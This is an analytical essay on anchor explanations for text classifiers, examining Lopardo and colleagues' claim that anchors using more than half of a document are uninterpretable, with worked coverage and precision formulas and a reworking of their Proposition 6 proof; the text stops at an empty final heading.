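# Whether an explanation that uses more than half of a document can mean anything to a reader

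## What an anchor is and what has been claimed about long ones

A local explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave the output it gave for one particular input. A program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative ones may have millions of parameters and no compact description, but there may still be a short explanation of why it called one review positive. An anchor is one kind of local explanation. Here it would be a set of words from the review that, when kept, makes the model very likely to give the same output whatever happens to the other words.

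The standard example comes from *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), in which a neural network labels the sentence "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor is the pair {not, bad}, because the label almost always stays the same when "movie" is replaced with another noun. The three researchers wanted to fix a fault in LIME, their earlier method, which gives each word in a sentence a numerical weight. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a sentence containing "not bad", and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will mispredict the model's label. The anchor has a clear condition, so the reader knows to expect "positive" when both words are present and to draw no conclusion when either is missing.

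The method only needs to query the model, so it works on any classifier. The features can be words in a text, attributes such as age or marital status in a table of personal data, or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) in an image.

### Altered copies and precision

Putting a number on "very likely" requires a set of altered sentences. A rule called the perturbation distribution, written D, generates them by changing only the free words, which are the ones outside the anchor. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, D replaces free words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words of similar meaning, so that the copies still read as English. Koszut's course slides on the method, *Anchors*, include the examples "This audio is not bad" and "This novel is not bad".

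By default, the released software does something cruder and replaces free words with the placeholder UNK. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gave the first theoretical analysis of anchors for text, using those default settings. It proves that the sampling is equivalent to flipping a fair coin independently for each free word, replacing the word with UNK on heads and keeping it on tails. For example, the typist's sentence about the fox could become "the quick brown UNK jumps UNK the lazy dog".

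Precision is the probability that the model's output stays the same on altered copies that keep the anchor. With f for the model, x for the original document and z for an altered copy:

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), where z comes from D with every word of A held fixed.

A set of words A from the document counts as an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ, where τ is the precision threshold. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, as does the common software. Nobody can compute prec(A) exactly for an arbitrary model, so the software estimates it from samples and requires high confidence that the true value is at least τ.

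The strictest explanation of this kind is a sufficient reason, a set of features that fixes the model's output whatever values the other features take. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) discusses it alongside the probabilistic sufficient reason, which only has to fix the output with at least a stated probability. An anchor at 0.95 is a probabilistic sufficient reason. Its 95% is always relative to D, so the same words can meet the threshold or miss it depending on how the text is altered.

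### Length, share and coverage

The length of an anchor, |A|, is the number of words in it, counting a repeated word each time it occurs. The share is that length divided by the length of the document, and "more than half" always means a share above 0.5. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" has a length of 2 and a share of 2/5, or 0.4. Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the method with a twenty-word restaurant review whose anchor, {great, not, bad, fine}, has a length of 4 and a share of 0.2.

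An anchor that uses more than half of a document can be short or long, depending on the document. In two of the datasets that Lopardo and colleagues use, restaurant reviews average 11 words and Yelp reviews average 133. In a review of average length, an anchor passes the halfway point at six words in the first dataset, which is a phrase, and at 67 words in the second, which is a paragraph.

An anchor's coverage measures how often it applies to other inputs, not how much of its own document it takes up. Long anchors have very low coverage. KServe's *Anchors Text Explanation for Movie Sentiment*, a tutorial for a model-serving system, gives an example with a short anchor. The input is a negative one-line review of eleven tokens, including the full stop, which ends by calling the film a "vapid exercise". The anchor is the single word "exercise", and its reported coverage is 0.5005. From that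 number alone, a reader who mistook coverage for the anchor's share of the document would think the anchor made up half the review.

Two definitions of coverage are in circulation. Ribeiro and colleagues define it by the perturbation distribution:

cov(A) = P(z contains every word of A), where z comes from D with nothing held fixed.

Lopardo and colleagues define coverage as the proportion of documents in a corpus that contain the anchor. Their restaurant anchor has a coverage of 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews contain all four words. Seldon's *Anchors*, the documentation of a widely used open-source version, defines coverage on one page both as a proportion of "the population", in the general introduction, and as a fraction of "sampled instances", in connection with the text explainer. Seldon's code uses the second definition. Its search routine draws altered copies with an empty anchor,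 then counts those in which all the candidate's words have survived.

Under the coin-flipping rule this coverage has a simple formula. Each word of the document survives with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. The anchor applies to a copy only if all |A| of its words survive, so

cov(A) = 1/2 × 1/2 × … × 1/2 = 2^(-|A|).

One word gives a coverage of 0.5, which matches KServe's 0.5005 up to sampling error. Four words give 0.0625 and ten give about 0.001. Each added word halves coverage, so the shortest set of words that meets the precision threshold also has the greatest coverage. In *Nothing Else Matters*, a short forerunner of the main paper, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had minimised length directly and treated it as a proxy for the reader's effort.

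The formula follows from how the sampler replaces words, not from a property of language. If the software replaces words with some other probability p, coverage becomes (1 − p)^|A|. Some words may also be exempt from replacement. For instance, Seldon's option for swapping in similar words never replaces possessive pronouns, so a "my" in the anchor doesn't reduce coverage. In the corpus sense, longer anchors only tend to have lower coverage. Adding a word to an anchor can never raise the number of documents that contain it, but two rare words may well appear together in fewer documents than three common ones.

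By the formula, the four-word restaurant anchor should have a coverage of 0.0625 over altered copies. Lopardo and colleagues report 0.12, but they measure coverage over reviews, so the two figures don't conflict. Still, 0.12 seems high for four particular words appearing together in reviews that average eleven words, so the figure is probably best read as an illustration.

Coverage, 2^(-|A|), does not depend on the length of the document. A six-word anchor has coverage 1/64 whether it comes from an eleven-word review, where it is more than half of the text, or a 133-word review, where it is less than a twentieth. Optimising coverage therefore favours short anchors, but does not take into account how much of the document they make up. Coverage also soon becomes too small to estimate reliably as anchors get longer. Seldon's software estimates it from 10,000 copies by default, and on average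 fewer than one of those copies would keep every word of a fourteen-word anchor.

### The remarks about half a document

Lopardo and colleagues mention long anchors while defending a condition of a theorem, their Proposition 6. The theorem approximates the precision of an anchor for a simple kind of classifier, and it holds only when the anchor is no longer than half the document. They write that an explanation above this limit "does not occur in practice and is not really interpretable". In Appendix C.4, beside some simulations, they write that an anchor of that size "is not interpretable" and that the method "rarely returns such anchors".

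These sentences contain two claims. The first, a factual claim, is that anchors using more than half of a document never or hardly ever occur. The second, a claim about value, is that such an anchor would not be interpretable if it did occur.

Neither remark comes with a count. Testing the factual claim requires running the method on many documents and measuring the anchors. A single long anchor would refute "does not occur" but not "rarely". The result might also vary with the classifier, the length of the documents, the threshold and the way of altering the text, so a count on restaurant reviews may not apply elsewhere.

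Measuring how long anchors are cannot settle the claim about value, which concerns what a reader gets from a long anchor. That claim could be true or false however often long anchors occur. Lopardo and colleagues offer little argument for it. Earlier in the paper they say that anchors nearly as long as the document are "not very interesting" for interpretability, and they add that all of the example text would then be highlighted. This is persuasive when the anchor's share of the document is close to 1, but it does not obviously apply when the share is 0.55.

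*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023), a shorter, later companion paper, makes the claim about value more strongly. It defends the same condition by calling an explanation based on more than half the document "factually uninterpretable", and omits the earlier claim that such explanations are rare. Despite the word "factually", the defence now rests entirely on a judgement of value.

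Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the method, had taken a milder view. They dismiss only the extreme case, a rule that matches the input exactly. Such a rule is always a valid anchor, because with no free words left nothing can change the output. They called it "perfectly precise (yet useless)" in 2016 and "of little use" in 2018. But they also print a less extreme anchor that fixes nine of a person's twelve attributes to explain why a model predicts a high salary. They concede that this anchor gives little insight into the model and generalises badly, but say it does show that the person is very near the model's decision boundary, where almost any change would flip the prediction. Seldon's documentation tells users to read anchors with many conditions and small coverage in the same way. On the inventors' account, then, an explanation that uses well over half of the input can mean something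 to a reader, though not much.

### Four senses of "meaningful"

Part of the trouble is that nobody in this exchange defines "interpretable". *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, treats explainability as a matter of degree and lists twelve properties that an explanation can have more or less of. These properties can conflict. According to the review, an explanation should be complete, but completeness should be balanced against compactness. For anchors, distinguishing four senses of "meaningful" is enough to avoid confusion in most arguments. An anchor may be readable, selective, useful for predicting the model on new inputs, or true to the model. It can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, an anchor that contains every word of a document is exactly as readable as the document and is true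 to the model, with a precision of 1, but it selects nothing and doesn't help predict the model on any other document.

An anchor is readable if a person can take it in and keep it in mind. The relevant evidence is how long people need to take it in, how much they remember, and how hard they find it. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* cites psychological research finding that people can handle only four or five interacting variables before becoming overloaded. If that limit applies to words, readability depends on an anchor's length, not its share of the document, and a six-word anchor is nearly short enough. The limit may not apply directly, since several consecutive words can form one phrase that a reader takes in as a unit.

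An explanation is selective if it separates the words that mattered from those that did not. The share of the document it uses is evidence of selectivity, and assessing it does not require a reader study. But a low share is not enough, because a short anchor can pick the wrong words. Lopardo and colleagues built a classifier that ignores the word "indie" and ran the default software on it 100 times. "Indie" still appeared in four of the ten most frequent anchors. Researchers can catch this kind of error only with a model whose workings they already know.

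For Ribeiro and colleagues, the core of interpretability is whether people understand a model well enough to predict what it will do with an input they have not seen. The direct test is to show people explanations and then have them predict. Coverage in the corpus sense also matters, since a reader cannot use an anchor to predict anything if it fits no other document. Agreement between anchors matters too. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) repeated Ribeiro and colleagues' set-up on three tables of personal and financial data, with four types of model, and generated every anchor for the validation data. It found conflicting anchors in all the cases, although Ribeiro and colleagues had thought it unlikely that two anchors with opposite predictions would apply to the same input. The result is not specific to long anchors, and how much it would trouble a reader depends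 on how often new inputs fall where anchors conflict, but it shows that high precision on altered copies of an input does not guarantee sound predictions elsewhere.

An anchor is true to the model if it reflects what the model responds to. How convincing people find it is poor evidence of this. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time-series classifiers, repeats the warning that user studies often favour explanations that merely seem intuitive. It points instead to checks on the model itself: deleting the selected features to see whether the output changes, keeping only those features to see whether the output stays the same, and scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes.

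*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also bears on this last sense, with a theorem about anchors for decision trees of unlimited depth. For any anchor with a precision below 1, any finite set of inputs, and any tree that gives the known prediction for the original input, some other tree agrees with that tree on the whole set and still gives the anchor its stated precision. Learning the anchor therefore rules out nothing about how the model treats those inputs. An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 does rule something out, so whether an anchor is informative in this sense depends on its precision, not its brevity. The theorem covers a very flexible class of models, and a reader who knows that the model is simple can learn more from an anchor.

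*Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares anchors with explanations that guarantee the model's output outright, for linear classifiers that may also decline to answer. The anchors are much shorter, averaging 1.24 features on a spam dataset when the classifier does answer. On two other datasets the average is close to zero, because the model usually kept its output on 95% of altered copies even with no features held fixed. The paper does not consider the greater length of its own explanations a weakness and calls it "the natural cost" of full fidelity. Someone who takes "meaningful" to mean "true to the model" can accept that, and would need a better reason than length to reject an explanation that uses more than half of a document.

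## Arguments that an explanation using most of the text says little

Lopardo and colleagues treat it as nearly obvious that an anchor using more than half of a document is not interpretable. Four arguments could support this view: such an anchor may be close to trivial, it may fail to select some words over others, it may apply to almost no other document, or it may be too much for a reader to hold in mind. Their claim is about the anchor's share of the document, so an argument supports it only if it depends on that share. An argument that depends on the number of words would count against a long anchor in a long article whatever its share, but not against a short anchor that fills most of a short review.

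Some awkward cases help to separate how much of a text an explanation uses from how much it tells a reader. A 6-word anchor covers more than half of an 11-word review, while a 60-word anchor covers a tenth of a 600-word article. In a 100-word text, anchors of 49 and 51 words are just under and just over half, but nearly the same length. A 60-word anchor might also be one unbroken paragraph or 60 words scattered over the page. A heat map gives every word a weight, so it uses the whole text.

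### Triviality

1. The whole document is always an anchor, with a precision of 1, whatever the model.
2. Since this anchor is the same for every model, a reader learns nothing about any particular model from it.
3. An anchor that contains most of the document is close to the whole document.
4. So a reader learns next to nothing from it.

The first premise is true by definition. Ribeiro and colleagues rely on it to show that their search must stop, because the search can always fall back on the full text. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025) note in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* that an input is always a sufficient reason for its own classification, which they say is why they want explanations much smaller than the input. The second premise also seems right.

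The weak point is the step from the third premise to the conclusion. A reader can learn quite different things from two anchors of similar length. Suppose an anchor keeps ten words of an eleven-word review and leaves only "superb" free. A reader then knows that the model still classifies the review as positive without "superb", which is true of only some models.

Counting the possible anchors makes this more precise. There is one way to keep all eleven words, eleven ways to keep ten, and 462 ways to keep six. A reader who learns which words are in the anchor therefore learns nothing in the first case, a little in the second and much more in the third. But there are also 462 ways to keep five words, because choosing five to keep is the same as choosing six to drop. For the same reason, a 100-word text has as many possible 49-word anchors as 51-word ones. By this count, anchors of about half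 the text are the least trivial, and anchors become trivial as their share of the text approaches 1.

Lopardo and colleagues observe that longer anchors generally have higher precision, so a long list of words may pass the precision threshold largely because it is long. Learning that ten particular words of an eleven-word review form an anchor tells a reader little if most sets of ten would have passed. The reader learns more if the anchor is known to be the shortest one. If a search of every possible set returns six words out of eleven, then all 1,023 smaller sets failed. The released software doesn't justify quite so strong a conclusion, because it follows only a few candidates at each length (ten in the experiments of Ribeiro and colleagues) and may miss a short anchor.

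The shortest sufficient reason can be the entire input. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) describes a toy classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a hot day it always chooses the beach, so the temperature alone is a sufficient reason. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it chooses the mountain. Neither fact is sufficient alone, because the classifier chooses the cinema on a mild day with a friend who likes reading, and the beach on a hot day with the climber. The shortest sufficient reason for the mountain therefore includes both facts, a share of 1. A reader who knows that this reason is the shortest knows that the model combined the two facts, which is most of what there is to know about that decision.

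The whole input is a trivial explanation partly because the question is what suffices for the decision. Amgoud and Cooper also study necessary reasons, which have the form "if it were not the case that E, the decision would have been different". The whole input is not automatically a necessary reason. It is one for the hot day with the climber, since changing both facts always changes the outing, but not for the mild day, because a freezing day with a friend who likes skiing also leads to the mountain. Their Non-Triviality axiom excludes only the empty explanation.

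The full-text anchor is trivial because it would be the same for any model. A heat map of the weights from LIME, or from a similar method called SHAP, covers just as much text, but different models will usually produce different weights.

### Selection

Another argument is that explaining an event means picking, from its many causes, the few that answer the question. An anchor that contains most of the text leaves out very little, so on this view it is a poor explanation, even if the model's prediction really did depend on every word in it.

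Plenty of evidence supports the first premise as a description of people. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on explanation and concludes that people rarely, if ever, expect a complete cause, and instead settle on one or two causes. For example, psychologists have run experiments with a story, a few paragraphs long, about a fatal collision between a Mr Jones and a truck whose teenage driver had taken drugs. A diagram of the story contains over 20 events and 30 causes. Yet people asked to complete an "if only" sentence tended to name whatever was unusual that day, such as Mr Jones taking the scenic route home.

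In Miller's account, the two main principles that govern the choice are contrast and abnormality. Contrast means that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Six legs do not explain why a program labels a picture "fly" rather than "beetle", since beetles also have six. Abnormality means that unusual causes make better explanations. Faulty seals explain the Challenger disaster better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch, even though the shuttle could not have exploded without it.

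Neither principle specifies what proportion of a document an explanation can use. "One or two" is a count of causes, and contrast and abnormality select the relevant causes, however many there are. Anchors don't follow either principle, whatever their length, because a sufficient set has to contain everything needed to produce the model's prediction, the oxygen as well as the seals.

Even a correct explanation that uses a small share of the features can consist mostly of arbitrary ones. Subercaseaux and colleagues construct a model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, in which the first has a weight of 1,000 and each of the others has a weight of 1. The output is positive if the weights of the features present total at least 1,250. When every feature is present, each shortest sufficient reason has 251 members, consisting of the first feature and any 250 of the rest. That is about a quarter of the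 features, but 250 of the 251 are arbitrary.

Someone could also accept the first premise as a description but reject it as a standard. Bechlivanidis, Lagnado and colleagues write in *Concreteness and Abstraction in Everyday Explanation* that some philosophers think the ideal explanation would include everything with a causal role, although nobody could ever give it. On this view, people select because they have limited time and attention, so the selection argument is just a version of the argument from effort.

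Irrelevant material can do harm even when it is easy to take in. Miller describes experiments in which people predicted a student's grades from the number of hours the student studied each week, either 3 or 31. When the description also contained irrelevant details, people made less extreme predictions in both cases. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had chosen the details at random, which suggests that people normally assume the information they are given is relevant. A reader will probably assume the same of a highlighted word. But the harm in those experiments came from irrelevant details, and a long anchor may contain none. If the model needs all 60 words of an anchor, that anchor has less irrelevant material than a four-word anchor with one word the model ignores.

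The share of the text used has a more natural role in this argument than in the other three. An anchor that keeps 60 of 600 words leaves out 540, while one that keeps 6 of 11 leaves out five, so it is reasonable to say that the first is more selective. But there is no sudden change at half, since going from 49 of 100 words to 51 only adds two words to the explanation. The second premise also does not apply to a heat map, which grades the words instead of dropping any, and a reader can select among them by looking at the strongest colours.

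### Whether people prefer short explanations

The selection argument would be somewhat stronger if people reliably preferred explanations with fewer parts. The best-known evidence for this preference is Lombrozo's *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007), which measured simplicity by the number of causes. Students acted as doctors for an alien that had two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When the students had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

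In a second experiment, 144 students were also told how many aliens had each disease. Overall, 71% still chose the single disease, and over a third chose it even when the pair of diseases was ten times as probable. As a group, the students behaved as if the simpler explanation were four times as probable before they considered the numbers, and then took account of the numbers about as they should. In a later experiment, people no longer preferred the simpler explanation when the numbers made it clear that the complex one was more probable.

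The students in Lombrozo's experiments always had a simpler explanation available that accounted for everything. Reviewers of anchors often don't, because if a six-word anchor is the shortest one, there is no two-word anchor to prefer. Lombrozo's result is very clear evidence against padding. The students could have added another disease to the one that causes both of the alien's symptoms, but nobody deliberately did so in any of the experiments. People who think this way would object to an anchor with unnecessary words, but they need not object to one that is long because the model needs a lot of words.

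Later work suggests the preference is less general. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that it was strongest in cases like the alien's, where either one cause or two could explain two separate effects. The preference was modest when people chose between one cause and two jointly sufficient causes of a single effect, and it reversed with another causal structure. The modest result is the closest match for anchors, because an anchor is a set of words that are jointly sufficient for a single label.

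Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, argue from four studies that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. This would allow a long anchor for a decision that readers see as complicated, but probably not for the label on an eleven-word review. *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* proposes that people use simplicity as a sign that an explanation is probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the data. It also finds that people prefer simplicity more strongly in deterministic settings than in those that involve chance. Most text classifiers are deterministic, so this finding somewhat favours short anchors.

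*Inside Ockham's Razor* describes the preference for simplicity as well established in standard cases, and says that the studies in which people prefer complexity typically use different tasks and materials. This is some reason not to generalize too far from those studies.

None of this research settles whether readers learn little from a long anchor, since participants only said which explanation they found satisfying or better. Also, Lombrozo counted causes rather than words, and a reader would probably call the four words "not at all bad" one cause.

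### Generality

A third argument is that readers want an explanation so they can predict what the model will do with other documents, and a long anchor applies to almost none of them. An anchor applies only to documents that contain all of its words, and the more words it has, the fewer such documents exist.

The premises are largely true, but the quantity in them is the number of words, which by itself determines coverage under the coin-flipping rule.

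| Anchor | Share | Free words | Altered copies it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 11 words | 0.55 | 5 | 1 in 64 |
| 60 of 600 words | 0.10 | 540 | about 1 in 10^18 |
| 49 of 100 words | 0.49 | 51 | about 1 in 6 × 10^14 |
| 51 of 100 words | 0.51 | 49 | about 1 in 2 × 10^15 |

By this standard, the anchor that uses more than half of its text is much better than the one that uses a tenth of its article. The anchors just under and just over half differ by a factor of four, as do any two anchors whose lengths differ by two words, and both are useless for predicting anything else.

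In a real collection of documents, the number of texts an anchor applies to depends on how often its words occur together. Suppose a classifier sorts contracts and its anchor for one of them is a standard 60-word clause. Thousands of other contracts may contain the same clause, and the anchor would apply to all of them. Sixty words scattered over a newspaper article would probably never appear together again. The number of words is a rough guide to how often they occur together when the text is not boilerplate.

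The first premise is also open to doubt. Someone who has been refused a loan wants to know about their own application, and may not care what the model does with anybody else's. Readers who do want to predict the model can use several anchors. On a dataset about whether released prisoners reoffend, Ribeiro and colleagues found that a single anchor for one of their models applied to an average of 4.8% of the test cases, while ten anchors chosen by an algorithm to complement each other applied to about half. So even a shorter anchor normally has poor coverage on its own, and several together can make up for it. Combining 60-word anchors would not help much, because each applies to so few texts that ten of them would still cover almost none.

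### Effort

The last argument is that an explanation helps readers only if they can hold it in mind, and people can hold only a few items in mind at once. Researchers support this argument with a number more often than they do the others. Subercaseaux and colleagues credit a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller with the view that explanations of more than nine features are probably too large for people.

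That article, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, discusses two main kinds of experiment, neither of them about explanations. In one, people hear or see a single stimulus, such as a tone, and say which of several it was. They start to make mistakes when there are more than about seven to tell apart. In the other, people hear a list of digits, letters or words once and repeat it in order, and they manage about seven items. "Nine" is the upper end of seven plus or minus two. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review, *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, argued for a smaller limit of about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

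A highlighted review stays on the screen, unlike the items in a memory experiment of this sort, which are gone by the time people answer. Because the words of an anchor are joined by a plain "and", a reader can check them against a new document one at a time, without thinking about all of them together. The memory limits become relevant when someone has to apply an anchor later without looking at it, or compare several anchors in their head. For a reader with the text in front of them, a long anchor takes longer to check, and neither Miller's figure nor Cowan's measures that time.

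The unit in both works is the chunk, meaning whatever a person already treats as one thing. George Miller's article describes a person who had learned to recode binary digits in groups and could repeat 40 of them in a row. In a text, an anchor made of one unbroken paragraph of 60 words can be a single thought, and a reader can point to it by saying where it is. An anchor of 60 scattered words makes up the same share of the document but is far harder to take in, because the reader has to piece the words together without their sentences. The six words of the short review may amount to two phrases, well within either limit.

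So effort depends on the number of chunks, not on the share of the document used. The number of words matters only to the extent that words are chunks. A heat map of a 600-word article has 600 weights, but nobody reads them one by one, and when Ribeiro and colleagues showed people LIME's weights, they limited them to five.

Designers can also spread out the effort of reading a long explanation. In *Mediators*, a position paper on explaining language models through conversation, Feldhus, Ravichandran and Möller (2022) warn against packing too many chunks into one explanation and propose giving a small piece at each turn and letting the user ask for more. A long anchor could be shown this way, perhaps one sentence of the document at a time. They present a design without an experiment, so how well this would work remains to be seen.

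### Naming the words that do not matter

All four arguments assume that a reader is given an anchor as a list of the words in it, but the reader could instead be given the words it leaves out, since either set identifies the other. If an anchor keeps 590 words of a 600-word article, the short explanation "The model would almost always give the same label whatever happened to these ten words" is equivalent to one that lists the other 590.

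In a small model from Subercaseaux and colleagues, two explanations that use the same share of the input differ widely in precision. The model has five yes-or-no features with weights 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, and its output is positive if the weights of the features that are present add up to at least 5. The input has the first, fourth and fifth features, which add up to 6, so the output is positive. An explanation fixes some features at their values in the input, and its precision is the chance that the output stays positive when coin flips decide the rest. The best explanation with two features fixes the first as present and the third as absent, and has a precision of 7/8. The worst fixes the second as absent and the fifth as present, and has a precision of 1/8.

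No pair of features reaches 0.95, so the shortest anchor must have at least three. Fixing the first, third and fourth features gives a total of 7, and the other two can lower this by no more than 1, so the output is certain to stay positive. This anchor has a share of 0.6. It is the only set of three that works, and it contains the three features with the largest weights. A shorter way to say this is that the second and fifth features don't matter here. It would be odd to call this explanation uninterpretable because it uses more than half of the features.

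If a reader may list either the words in the anchor or the words left out, whichever are fewer, the list grows until the anchor reaches half of the document and then shrinks. This is the only respect in which half is special, and it counts against Lopardo and colleagues' limit. For an anchor of 51 words in a 100-word text, the reader can list the 49 words left out, which is no longer than the list for an anchor of 49 words.

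In short texts, anchors that leave few words free have another advantage. With n free words, the coin-flipping rule produces 2^n equally likely patterns of replacement. Four free words give 16 patterns, and if the label changed in just one of them, the precision would be 15/16, or about 0.94, which is below the threshold. So an anchor that leaves four or fewer words free must have a precision of exactly 1. In an eleven-word review, this covers every anchor of seven words or more. For these anchors, the label always stays the same, rather than almost always, though only in copies where the placeholder replaces words. A six-word anchor leaves five words free, so the label may change in one of the 32 patterns.

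An explanation in terms of free words resembles what philosophers and psychologists call a semifactual, an "even if" statement such as "even if the reviewer had not mentioned the parking, the model would have called the review positive". People use semifactuals to say that something made no difference, whereas they use the usual "if only" counterfactuals to identify something that did.

A list of free words is a stronger and more useful claim than an ordinary "even if" statement, because it covers many changes at once instead of one. If a review contains both "superb" and "delightful", and a model needs only one of them to label it positive, the label would be positive even if "superb" were missing, and also even if "delightful" were missing. But the two words cannot both be free, since the label changes when both are missing. A reader who collected true "even if" statements about single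 words could therefore end up with a badly wrong idea of what the model ignores.

Readers can also read too much into the list of free words. A word is free as long as the anchor's words stay the same, but the model may still use it in other cases. In the model with 1,000 features, each of the 999 minor features is free in some of the shortest sufficient reasons and fixed in others. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex could learn from one anchor that sex made no difference to one decision, provided everything in the anchor stayed the same. That may be what the applicant needs to know, but it does not show that the model ignores sex in other decisions.

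A reader also learns less from free words about how the model reached its decision. Knowing which words to disregard narrows the search, but the reader still has to make sense of the rest of the text. For a prediction like the one with the nine-attribute anchor, Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME's weights may be preferable because they give some insight into what the features do, although readers may still misapply them. They suggest this even though a set of weights can use at least as much of the input as the long anchor.

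The reply works best at the extremes. For an anchor of 330 words in a 600-word article, the alternative is a list of the 270 free words, which is an improvement only if those words form something a reader can name, such as a quoted interview or the last three paragraphs.

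## Where the limit of half the document comes from in the proof

Lopardo and colleagues needed a limit on anchor length for their Proposition 6, a formula that approximates the precision of an anchor when the classifier is linear. They use the limit in one step of the proof, to keep a quantity from getting too close to zero. Half the document is a convenient limit, but three-quarters or nine-tenths would also have worked.

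### The score of an altered copy

The classifiers in Proposition 6 work on word counts. They first turn a document into a list of numbers by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a common weighting that multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the document by a measure of how rare the word is in a collection. If the collection has N documents and N_j of them contain word j, the rarity is

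v_j = log((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1.

In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word has a rarity of 1 if it occurs in every review and about 7.2 if it occurs in only one, regardless of word order.

A linear classifier multiplies each of these numbers by a learned coefficient λ_j and adds the results to a constant λ_0. The total is called the score, and the classifier outputs "positive" if the score is above zero. Logistic regression is the best-known example. Let m_j be the number of times word j occurs in the document, and let w_j = λ_j v_j be the amount each occurrence adds to the score.

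In an altered copy, a coin flip decides whether each free word stays or becomes UNK. The classifier has never seen UNK and gives it no weight, so replacing a word has the same effect as deleting it. If the anchor holds a_j of the m_j occurrences of word j fixed, those always count, and each of the other m_j − a_j occurrences adds either w_j or nothing, with equal probability. The score of a copy is therefore a fixed amount plus a sum of independent random terms, one for each free word. Its mean and variance are

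mean = λ_0 + ½ Σ w_j (m_j + a_j)

variance = ¼ Σ w_j² (m_j − a_j).

A sum of many independent terms approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) if no few terms dominate it. Precision is the probability that the score stays above zero, so it should be close to the same probability for a normal variable with this mean and variance. Lopardo and colleagues write this as

L(A) = −mean / √variance

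prec(A) ≈ 1 − Φ(L(A)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The average score lies −L(A) standard deviations above zero, and a precision of 0.95 requires about 1.645 of them.

For example, suppose a review has 100 words, all different, and a classifier labels it positive when at least 70 of them are present. Each w_j is 1 and λ_0 can be −69.5. With 50 words in the anchor, an average copy keeps 75 words, so the mean score is 5.5. The standard deviation is about 3.54, L(A) is about −1.56, and the approximate precision is 0.94, just too low. With 51 words, the approximate precision is 0.96. An exact count of the coin-flip patterns gives the same two precisions to two decimals, so the shortest anchor has a share of 0.51. The classifier is artificial, but it is linear and satisfies every condition that Proposition 6 places on classifiers, so a shortest anchor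 longer than half the document is consistent with the theorem.

### The step that uses the limit

Proposition 6 bounds the error of the approximation. If no w_j is zero and |A| is at most b/2, where b is the number of words in the document, then the true precision differs from 1 − Φ(L(A)) by at most

7.15 × (max w_j² / min w_j²)^(3/2) × (max m_j / min m_j)^(3/2) / √d,

where d is the number of distinct words in the document.

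The proof starts from the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far the distribution of a sum of independent terms can be from a normal distribution. In the version that the proof uses, the error is at most 0.56 times a fraction. The numerator of the fraction adds up how far each term tends to stray from its own mean, with the distances cubed, and the denominator is the variance of the whole sum raised to the power 3/2. (The appendix prints 7.15 at this point, but 7.15 is the constant that results at the end, after the proof has multiplied 0.56 by 16√2/√π.)

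The proof bounds the numerator from above by replacing every weight with the largest weight and every word count with the largest count. This step does not use the length of the anchor.

The denominator needs a bound from below, because a fraction with a tiny denominator can be huge. Replacing every weight with the smallest one gives

variance ≥ ¼ × min w_j² × (b − |A|).

The last factor, b − |A|, is the number of free words. If the anchor can be as long as the document, this number can be zero, which makes the variance zero and the bound infinite. The proof uses the condition |A| ≤ b/2 only to guarantee that at least b/2 words are free, so that ⅛ can replace ¼ and b can replace b − |A|. Since b is at least d times the smallest word count, everything can then be written in terms of d.

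### Any share below 1 would do

The same step works for a limit of c instead of one half, where c is any fixed share below 1. Lopardo and colleagues do not work this out, but it takes one line. If |A| ≤ cb, then at least (1 − c)b words are free, and

variance ≥ ¼ × (1 − c) × min w_j² × min m_j × d.

The proof divides by the variance raised to the power 3/2, so the error bound keeps the same form, but the constant 7.15 becomes about 2.53 × (1 − c)^(−3/2). The table shows this constant for several limits, and how many distinct words a document needs for the bound to fall below 0.05 if all words have equal weights and equal counts.

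| Longest anchor allowed | Constant | Distinct words needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of the document | 3.9 | about 6,000 |
| 50% | 7.15 | about 20,000 |
| 51% | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 75% | 20 | about 160,000 |
| 90% | 80 | about 2.6 million |

Moving the limit from 50% to 51% loosens the bound by 3%, and moving it from 50% to 90% loosens it by a factor of 5^(3/2), or about 11. For any fixed limit c, the bound still shrinks to zero as documents get longer, which is what a theorem of this kind is meant to establish.

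Even the factor of 11 comes mostly from a shortcut in the proof. The numerator counts every distinct word, although a word that the anchor holds fixed everywhere does not vary and so contributes nothing. If the numerator counts only free words, as the denominator does, the bound is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of free words. Increasing the anchor's share of the document from 50% to 90% then multiplies the bound by √5, or about 2.2.

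### Free words, not shares

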